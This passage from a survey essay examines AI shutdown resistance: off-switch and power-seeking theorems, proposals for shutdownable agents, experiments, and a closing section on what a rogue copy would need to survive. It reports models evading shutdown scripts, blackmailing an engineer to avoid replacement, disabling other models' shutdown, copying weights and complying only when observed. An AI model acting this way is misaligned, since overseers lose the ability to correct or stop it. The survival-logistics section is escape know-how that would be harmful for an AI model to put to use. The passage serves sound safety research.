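0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This exceeds 4 only while *e* is below one third. If the human makes mistakes more than a third of the time, the robot will bypass her, even though its only goal is to benefit her.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's judgement. With the same two payoffs, the margin for human error shrinks quickly as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

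| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate below which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | None |

An AI that is certain of its goal, and of how well an action serves that goal, gains nothing by deferring to a human, and it loses by deferring if there is any chance that the human will wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. They don't think bypassing a human is always wrong, and write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. This example is awkward for anyone who hopes the game will solve the problem of superintelligence, because adults might be roughly as unfit to oversee a superintelligence as the toddler is to oversee the car.

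An AI that greatly overestimates its uncertainty about what humans want will be ineffective, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI loses more effectiveness when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance between uncertainty and usefulness. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when human rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

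The robot in the game also has only one source of information about the human's wishes, her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to act.

Carey challenges a deeper assumption, that the AI starts with the right model of human preferences. In his example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences that only the human knows. The AI's formula for the human's values is correct in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, a programmer's sign error makes it give +54 instead of −50.

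The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. It calculates that the action is good in both cases, so it interprets an instruction to stop as human error. This happens in 5% of games, with a loss of 50 each time, and the resulting average loss of 2.5 per game is enough to make the human lose overall. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to use it. Its uncertainty about the human's preferences doesn't help either, because that uncertainty doesn't extend to the formula that contains the mistake.

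Carey then hard-codes the AI to shut down on command, and the human again expects to come out ahead, by 0.9. But if the AI can find a route that avoids the places where the command works, the problem returns. He concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small module that people have verified is correct, and not on the AI being right about everything it believes about human values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the model as a subject for future work. Their result is still a good reason to build uncertainty into AI, but that uncertainty offers the least protection when something in the design has gone wrong, which is the situation off switches are for.

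### Thornley's shutdown theorem

Thornley asked in a 2024 paper what would follow if an agent met some fairly ordinary conditions of rational choice. His agent faces a shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, pay attention to it only to make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. The theorem rests on six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
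- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It favours a higher chance of an outcome it prefers.
- It does not care about shifts of probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It plans ahead by predicting what it would choose at later steps.
- It cares about what results from interfering with the button, and has no objection to the interference itself.

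Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) summarise the theorem in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer either that the shutdown button is pressed or that it stays unpressed, and will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly. An AI that could do more towards its goal by continuing to run will try to prevent a press.

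Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down, and that a request would change those preferences. He gives the example of his dog, which picked up something disgusting on a walk and wanted to eat it, but preferred to obey once told to drop it. An AI would learn from a shutdown request that people expect something bad to happen if it continues, which might be enough to make shutdown the better option by its own standards, as in the off-switch game. Interfering with the button would also now mean disobeying, so an AI that cares about respecting people's wishes would no longer be indifferent to interfering, and the sixth assumption would fail.

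Thornley argues that training an AI to always do what people want would be hard. Thorstad replies that occasional disobedience is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him.

The reply works for an AI that already cares about people's wishes, or has a sound model of them. But Carey's faulty AI received a clear instruction and drew the wrong lesson from it, and an AI that cared only about its task would learn from a shutdown request that its task was in danger. Benavoli and colleagues come close to Thorstad's position when they propose making the AI's preference about shutdown depend on the instruction it receives. They call the idea simple but warn that it is hard to learn from data about human preferences. Thornley's theorem therefore does not rule out a shutdownable AI, but it identifies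 something that designers would have to put into one, because competent pursuit of a goal will not supply it.

### Goals that fit the training

Another group of theorems is meant to show that most goals would give an AI reason to resist shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under most ways of assigning rewards to the states of an environment, an optimal agent tends to keep its options open. Their argument relies on symmetry: if the rewards in any assignment that favours a dead end are swapped among the states, more of the resulting assignments favour the part of the environment with more places to go. In such models, shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so it leaves no options open.

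Thorstad tests this with an environment he calls Dreamland. Designers replace the off state with a large network of states, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. An agent can move around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Either the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like being off. In the second case, counting the available states does little to predict what an agent will do.

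Real developers do not pick goals at random from all possible goals. To account for training, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered only the goals compatible with it, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. Many goals can meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, an agent received a reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

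Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue into states it has never visited. Training has not constrained the rewards the agent assigns to those states. The agent can return to some of them and collect their reward many times, but it can collect the reward for shutting down only once. For any goal that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these repeatable states produces a new goal that fits the training equally well but makes continuing the better choice.

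If there are *n* such repeatable states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that oppose it. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is half with one repeatable state, 90% with nine, and 99% with ninety-nine.

To turn a share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit. Thorstad considers this assumption implausible and gives the example of a person who finds an unattended albino snake. The person could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. Adding options to this list hardly changes the chance that a decent person walks away, even if they have never seen an albino snake before. Modern AI systems also apply what they have learned to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is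 unlikely to steal an albino one, and it might similarly recognise that it should honour a shutdown request.

This objection seriously weakens the number, and Krakovna and Kramar would probably not dispute that. The random draw is one of several simplifying assumptions that they list and invite others to relax. The others include that the agent learns a goal at all, that it gives great weight to distant rewards, and that it cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Turner himself has warned that trained systems do not necessarily try to maximise reward, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies this warning to the whole family of theorems.

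The weaker claim that good behaviour in training is compatible with more than one goal still holds, and CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong one. Thorstad grants that there may be a real, related concern, since training may give AI systems little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks. If so, their behaviour in a real emergency would depend on how well they generalised from quite different situations. They might generalise well, but neither the theorem nor the snake example shows how likely that is.

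### Agents indifferent to how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes solving this problem by training agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. The theorems all assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley drops that assumption and gives his agents preferences only between runs of the same length. They would rather do more than less in a run of ten steps, but they have no preference between any run of ten steps and any run of twenty.

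Thornley illustrates the effect with an AI that has gone wrong and cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down. If it allows this, it will probably stop after one step. If it resists, it will probably get a second step, but the effort costs it one paperclip:

| Length of run | If it allows shutdown | If it resists |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 0 paperclips |
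| Two steps | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser would resist, because resisting gives 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown gives 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options within each row. For a run of one step, allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip and resisting gives none. For a run of two steps, allowing shutdown gives 3 and resisting gives 2. The agent doesn't resist, because allowing shutdown gives more in both rows and it puts no value on moving from the first row to the second. The proposal is attractive as a precaution against failures of alignment because people can stop the AI even though its goal is as bad as before.

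The proof rules out resistance only when resisting means giving up something the agent values, as the paperclip maximiser would have to give up a paperclip.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tried to train such agents. Their agents move around small grids collecting coins, and each grid has a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, an agent has time to reach a coin worth 2 if it doesn't press the button and a coin worth 4 if it does. The ideal agent presses the button half the time, at random, and takes the most valuable coin it can reach either way.

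To produce this behaviour, the researchers run an agent through the same grid many times and lower its reward for repeating a run length. The reward for a coin is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *c* is the value of the coin, *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *i* is the number of the current attempt, and *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length. The researchers set λ to 0.9. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses the same length on its second attempt as on its first gets about 5% less than the basic reward, and one that switches gets about 5% more. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose at random.

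On grids they had not seen before, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for usefulness and slightly higher for neutrality. They scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with ordinary training, depending on the training algorithm. A language model that answered written versions of the same problem scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. In a post also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team names two language models it trained this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are small, and choosing among five written options is far simpler than the work people would want from a capable agent. Cullen and colleagues call experiments in larger and more realistic environments a priority.

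Thorstad objects that the design sacrifices too much performance. He compares these agents to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off having kept the money, so they should not pay. This ignores that paying affects the chance of jail, just as an agent that is neutral about run length ignores that it could do more good by running longer. In the grid with two coins, an agent that always pressed the button would collect 4 each time, while a perfectly neutral agent would average 3. If the larger coin were worth 400, the figures would be 400 and 201. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with what was possible in a run of the length it chose.

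Thornley had already answered the objection that his agent reasons badly. A person who prefers being free to being in jail would be mistaken to ignore how their choice affects the odds of each. Thornley's agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one, so it ignores nothing that matters to it. Even if this shows the agent is rational, people could still lose useful work.

Cullen and colleagues admit that total coins collected would better match the everyday meaning of usefulness. They reject that measure because an agent that scored well on it would have to prefer longer runs, and such an agent is liable to resist shutdown. They therefore accept fewer coins in exchange for the safety property. They also expect capable agents in the real world to behave less oddly than agents in a grid. A real-world agent could never be certain how long it would run, and Thornley argues that this uncertainty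 would stop it from choosing run lengths at random. It would instead do its work as well as it could, as if it had no influence over the chance of shutdown.

If that is right, the agent would perform worse mainly on tasks where it would have to work to keep itself running, for instance by protecting its server from a power cut. People could take over much of that work. So Thorstad's objection is correct for the grids and may be much less serious elsewhere, though nobody has yet shown this with a capable agent on realistic tasks.

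Other designs let the AI have ordinary preferences but rank them by priority. Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could compensate for evading it. Nayebi puts deference to people first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, with the task last. He proves that this ranking would meet the shutdown criteria in a one-round game, and that if the AI learns the goals only approximately, the chance of failure rises with the size of the errors. Like Thornley's proposal, these designs depend on training that produces the intended preferences, and a proof is of little use if developers can't tell whether it has.

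### The premise that carries the weight

The theorems are valid, and Thorstad does not claim otherwise. He and the people he criticises disagree about one empirical question, which is what aims and dispositions training would give a very capable AI. The conclusion that the AI would resist shutdown follows easily if training leaves it with aims it could better achieve by continuing to run, and if those aims outweigh any disposition to let people stop it. Otherwise, instrumental convergence shows only that survival would be useful to the AI, and the theorems describe agents that may never be built.

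*The Veto Variable* calls it an open question whether frontier models internally represent shutdown as undesirable. Researchers could answer part of it by examining what happens inside a model when its input indicates that someone intends to turn it off. They would first have to show that their methods work on models trained to represent shutdown as undesirable and to hide that they do.

Behavioural tests could settle more if the model received a clear request to shut down and a reason for it, in a situation unlike its training, with an important task unfinished and no sign that anyone was watching. Palisade Research's experiments, in which some models got around a shutdown script to continue with maths problems, meet only a few of these conditions. Changes in the results from one generation of models to the next would also matter. If Thorstad is right, deference will become more reliable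 as models understand people better. If more capable models instead resisted shutdown unless they expected a penalty, that would be strong evidence for the premise he rejects.

The case for concern about shutdown resistance can rest on weaker results than the case against it. Developers run very large numbers of copies of their models and can't foresee every situation the copies will face, so even a low rate of resistance could matter if a system that resisted had the means to succeed.

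## Whether AI systems resist shutdown now: the experiments

Theory doesn't settle how real AI systems will behave after training, so researchers have begun to test them. They put a model in a situation where shutdown conflicts with its task, or with something else it might protect, and count how often it resists. The results range from resistance in nearly every trial to no resistance in a thousand trials, and sometimes vary this much for the same model when the instruction is worded differently.

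Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the resistance. The model may be trying to finish its task. It may be imitating the rebellious AIs of science fiction, which are common in its training data. Or training may have given it a drive to survive, regardless of its task. Clearer instructions might stop the resistance if the model is only trying to finish its task, but probably not if it has a drive to survive.

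### The maths-problem experiment

The best-known study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The researchers ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen large language models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, which it fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would start a script that shut the model down. A compliant model would make the request and stop, leaving problems unsolved. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model answered later problems anyway.

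Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The more informative trials added an instruction to allow shutdown. When this instruction was in the user's message, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the wording made clear that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% only when the wording also gave it priority over "literally any other instruction".

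Schlatter and colleagues also found that moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers set standing rules, consistently made models less obedient, even though models are supposed to give these rules more weight than the user's messages. This effect probably explains an apparent contradiction in the figures for Grok 4. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%, and 97% is also the highest rate in the study for any model with an explicit instruction not to interfere.

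Palisade also varied what it told models shutdown would mean. According to TRT World, models resisted more often when they read that "you will never run again". Of the study's results, this one looks most like a drive to survive, but the phrase also makes the situation sound more like a science fiction plot, so the models could have been imitating such stories.

### The Google DeepMind re-test

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the models were simply unsure which of two instructions to follow. They built a similar environment and ran 1,000 trials of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting the model as compliant only if its next step was the request that would shut it down, so even pausing to save its work counted as a failure.

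| Version of the test | Trials in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one and its machine will be wiped | 100% |
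| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 trials each. Gemini may have sometimes failed to comply earlier because it suspected that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Its written reasoning included this speculation in 89% of its failures in the second version. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that this is another puzzle.

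They conclude that the environment is better evidence of accidents, in which a model misreads what people want, than of models pursuing their own agenda. They do not claim their wording would work everywhere. Even in their own environment, 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Palisade's researchers accept that ambiguity plays a part but say it "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science. They think the most likely cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. If the rewards depend on finishing tasks, a model may learn to put that ahead of following instructions carefully. *Help keep AI under human control*, a later post about Palisade's work, describes the result as models that "go hard" at tasks. The two teams therefore agree that most of the resistance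 came from models putting the task first, and disagree mainly about how much a well-written instruction can reduce it.

In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one critic argued that the models had still shown instrumental convergence, because they had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them and had merely given more weight to an explicit instruction. People can't write such an instruction for every undesirable shortcut. One of the post's authors replied that a goal a model takes from its instructions is far less dangerous than one it carries from context to context, because people can set limits when they assign the goal. This is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of goal, but it assumes that models will respect the limits wherever people write them, and Palisade's system-prompt result shows that they sometimes don't.

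### Thorstad's four reasons for caution

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He objects to the further inference that future systems would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He gives four reasons:

- Solving maths problems harms nobody, so the study doesn't show what a model would do if staying on meant disaster.
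- It is a single study of a single task.
- The trouble lay largely with one model, Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety. Most results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
- The Google DeepMind re-test removed the behaviour by explaining how to comply, and the models still complied when they learned the reason for the shutdown.

The lack of any harm is the most important of these, because a model may be more likely to obey an instruction to stop when people's lives depend on it. The low stakes also make the results more worrying, since many models resisted even though they had almost nothing to gain from another maths problem. The point about Grok 4 holds only for trials with a clear instruction in the user's message. Without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did. The re-test is reassuring only if somebody has given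 the right instruction before the emergency, or can still get the model to read it.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers a stronger motive and a more harmful way to act on it. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main scenario, which Anthropic had first used on its own Claude Opus 4. The model works at a fictional company and can read the company's emails. It learns that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision is having an affair.

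Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of trials. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life, and most of them took actions that led to his death.

Anthropic called the second scenario "extremely contrived" and said that both scenarios forced the model to choose between failure and harm. A real workplace would offer other options, such as raising an objection. The high rates therefore show how models behaved when researchers had removed better choices. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people might interrupt AI agents, similarly says that shutdown experiments in general show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

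The prompts also drew criticism. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes Google DeepMind research published in March 2026, which found that models schemed to preserve themselves largely because the prompts stressed how important their goal was. The behaviour nearly disappeared without such language, which businesses almost never use in their prompts.

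Yet Lynch's team had also run the blackmail test without assigning the model a goal, and had told it that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. A passage quoted in the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post gives some of the models' stated reasons. Some responses expressed distrust of the claim about the replacement, and others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical." Lynch's team could not tell how far this reflected a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up. It is hard to explain the result as an attempt to finish a task, but the scenario's secret affair and deadline may push a model towards blackmail as strongly as an assigned goal would.

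### Models that protect other models

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether models would also act to prevent another AI's shutdown. The team, from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. At a fictional company, each model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held that other model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers didn't ask the tested model to prevent this, and gave it only information about how well the two had worked together.

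All eight models sometimes protected another model. They gave failing work a passing grade, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the weights to another server, or followed the rules only when they appeared to be observed. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled shutdown for a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and sometimes trying to talk the user out of it. Open refusal is much easier to oversee than sabotage, but it can still delay a shutdown.

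Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it knew of another model, and in 1% when it did not. A strong drive to survive should have appeared in both conditions.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication done through the Second Look Fellowship research programme, covered five of the eight models. In most scenarios, it confirmed that models did more for peers they had worked well with, but the sizes of the effects were less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results from its published ones when it re-ran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model since, so the 99.7% figure is weak evidence of how Gemini 3 Flash behaves today.

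The replication team then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they protected the AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the original researchers as suggesting two possible explanations, a general aversion to harming others or "something resembling AI solidarity". The result with the human employee favours the first. A general aversion is less sinister than solidarity, but it would still be a problem for anyone relying on one AI to report that another should be shut down.

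### Rates in models from 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test, which covers seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The team, which includes Thornley, inserted requests to stop at various points in recordings of AI agents doing software work and recorded what each model did next. The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to notice of an emergency elsewhere in the company. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their real operator. Any attempt to delay the shutdown, refuse it or keep working counted as non-compliance.

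Across 63,000 trials, non-compliance averaged 0.8% on a set of software bugs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Rates varied widely between models. On the developer sessions, four of the seven models complied every time, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model, ignored or refused 18.2% of the plain requests to stop. Some models confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine and still did not stop.

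The researchers also ran the test without the signature check. In a further experiment, they hid false shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, so that stopping was the mistake. On the command-line tasks, the results were:

| Model | Did not stop for a real request, with signature check | Did not stop for a real request, without the check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
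| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable caution. An attacker can easily disable an agent that stops whenever it reads an instruction to stop, but an agent that doesn't always follow such instructions will sometimes ignore its operator. Claude Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests and none of the signed ones. Giving operators a reliable way to prove who they are seems to be an easy improvement, although it didn't help with DeepSeek V4 Pro on these tasks.

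These rates are much lower than those in the maths experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Palisade counted a model as resisting only if it interfered with a shutdown mechanism, whereas Biyani and colleagues counted any failure to stop on request. The nearest comparison is with Palisade's trials in which the user's message told the model to allow shutdown. xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 72% of those, while Grok 4.6 failed to stop in at most 7.3% of the newer trials on either benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 resisted in 0% of the same Palisade trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to stop in at most 3.7% of the newer ones on either benchmark. xAI's models have probably improved a great deal, while OpenAI's had little room to improve.

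Blackmail rates have fallen more clearly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios much like the test. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found new failures in models from six developers, including secret sabotage of research that a model objected to. They warn against ranking models by these results because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and fitted some details to particular models. Resistance on the older tests has fallen, at least for some developers, but it is unclear how much it has fallen in situations nobody has trained for.

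Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored 0.95 and 0.98 on average. The developer sessions scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real AI use, so the low rate of non-compliance in those sessions is more credible evidence than the benchmark results.

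### Finishing the task, imitating stories or surviving

Models' tendency to put finishing the task first explains the most results. It fits how Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once it had finished its maths problems, and it fits what models write when they fail to stop. Biyani and colleagues found that models put the task first in 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the dataset, and in others wrote that the work was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that ended with an order to terminate as a reason to hurry. Such statements may not reveal the real cause, and in many responses the models gave no reason.

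*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides better evidence because it changed one factor at a time. It gave ten models realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In some tasks, the shortcut meant disabling a shutdown or cost control. Models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 trials, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official route, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Framing the situation as a threat to the model's existence had no comparable effect, although a model with a strong drive to survive should have reacted to that threat.

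Models blackmailed people even when they had no assigned goal, which attachment to a task doesn't explain. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of chats, so the model had learned little from it about how to behave as an agent. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests it was partly playing a character. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

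This is good evidence that stories influence how models behave, but it doesn't prove that stories caused the blackmail, since good examples might reduce bad behaviour whatever caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning did not make Claude's behaviour worse, which seems to conflict with Palisade's explanation. Both explanations could be right, because Palisade was explaining why other companies' models persisted with a task, and Anthropic why Claude resorted to blackmail.

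A learned drive to survive has the weakest support. The phrase "you will never run again" increased resistance in Palisade's trials, and some models wrote about self-preservation before blackmailing someone. But Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement in all 1,000 trials once its instructions were clear. At most, current models seem to have a mild preference for staying on, which clear instructions easily override.

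None of these tests would reliably detect a drive that a model concealed. Biyani and colleagues note that their test covers only goals that people gave the model in its instructions, and that a model which manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. They suggest running the test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals. A model can also do harm without such a drive, for example by blackmailing an engineer because AIs do so in novels, or by disabling its off switch to finish a spreadsheet.

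## Whether an AI could survive an attempt to stop it

An AI that resists shutdown will still stop when its operator cuts the power, unless another copy is running on a machine the operator can't reach. That copy would need weights outside the developer's control, hardware able to run them, electricity, upkeep, and either money to pay for the hardware or stolen access to it. How hard these are to get depends mostly on the size of the model.

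| What the copy needs | Small open-weight model | Largest frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights outside the developer's control | Anyone can download them | If the model is closed, somebody has to steal or leak a file of several terabytes |
| Hardware | One data-centre chip, or a good gaming computer | Dozens of chips with fast links between them |
| Electricity | About as much as a household appliance | Tens of kilowatts, including cooling |
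| Money or stolen access | The rent of one server, or one badly protected machine | The rent of a whole cluster, or a theft its owner would probably notice |
| Upkeep | Replacing copies as people find and delete them | The same, but each lost copy is much harder to replace |

### Hardware, money and upkeep

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Each number in the weights, called a parameter, takes two bytes in a common uncompressed format, so a model with 27 billion parameters fills 54 GB. Air, Volkov and colleagues ran a model of that size on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the same model would fill about 14 GB and fit into a good gaming computer, though this much compression usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

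Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but the largest open-weight models give some idea. The download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the best model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 5.6 TB, enough to fill the memory of 70 chips with 80 GB each, and the chips need more memory for the text they are processing. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to about 18 chips. The chips also have to exchange data continually, so the same number of machines scattered across the internet would run the model extremely slowly. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, an earlier model of the same size, Martindale (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* that running it at scale took serious hardware.

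According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%. A hidden copy of a very large model would therefore probably be in a data centre where the owner or the government could cut it off. But Bogaart and colleagues also report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so searchers will have more places to check.

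Running a model can be cheap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run at about $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices for access through a company, which could cut a customer off, but they suggest that a small model could do a lot of work on little money. The model might earn the money online, steal it or get it from a human sponsor.

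An AI could also steal computing power. Criminals already do this when they secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, and open-weight models are becoming capable of breaking into computers. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

Upkeep is the least studied of the five requirements. If a copy is hidden on somebody's server, the owner does much of the upkeep by paying the electricity bill and replacing broken parts. But the owner also installs security updates, changes passwords and wipes machines, so the AI would have to keep finding new places to run. Its weights would also stay fixed unless it could train itself, while the defenders' own AI improved every few months. It could download a newer open-weight model and pass on its instructions, but the newer model might not follow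 them.

An AI running on other people's machines also needs people to keep the power on. To do without them, it would have to run power stations and repair or build chips, presumably with robots. Surviving an attempt to remove it from those machines is therefore much easier than surviving the collapse of the society around it, and an AI could become capable of the first long before the second.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

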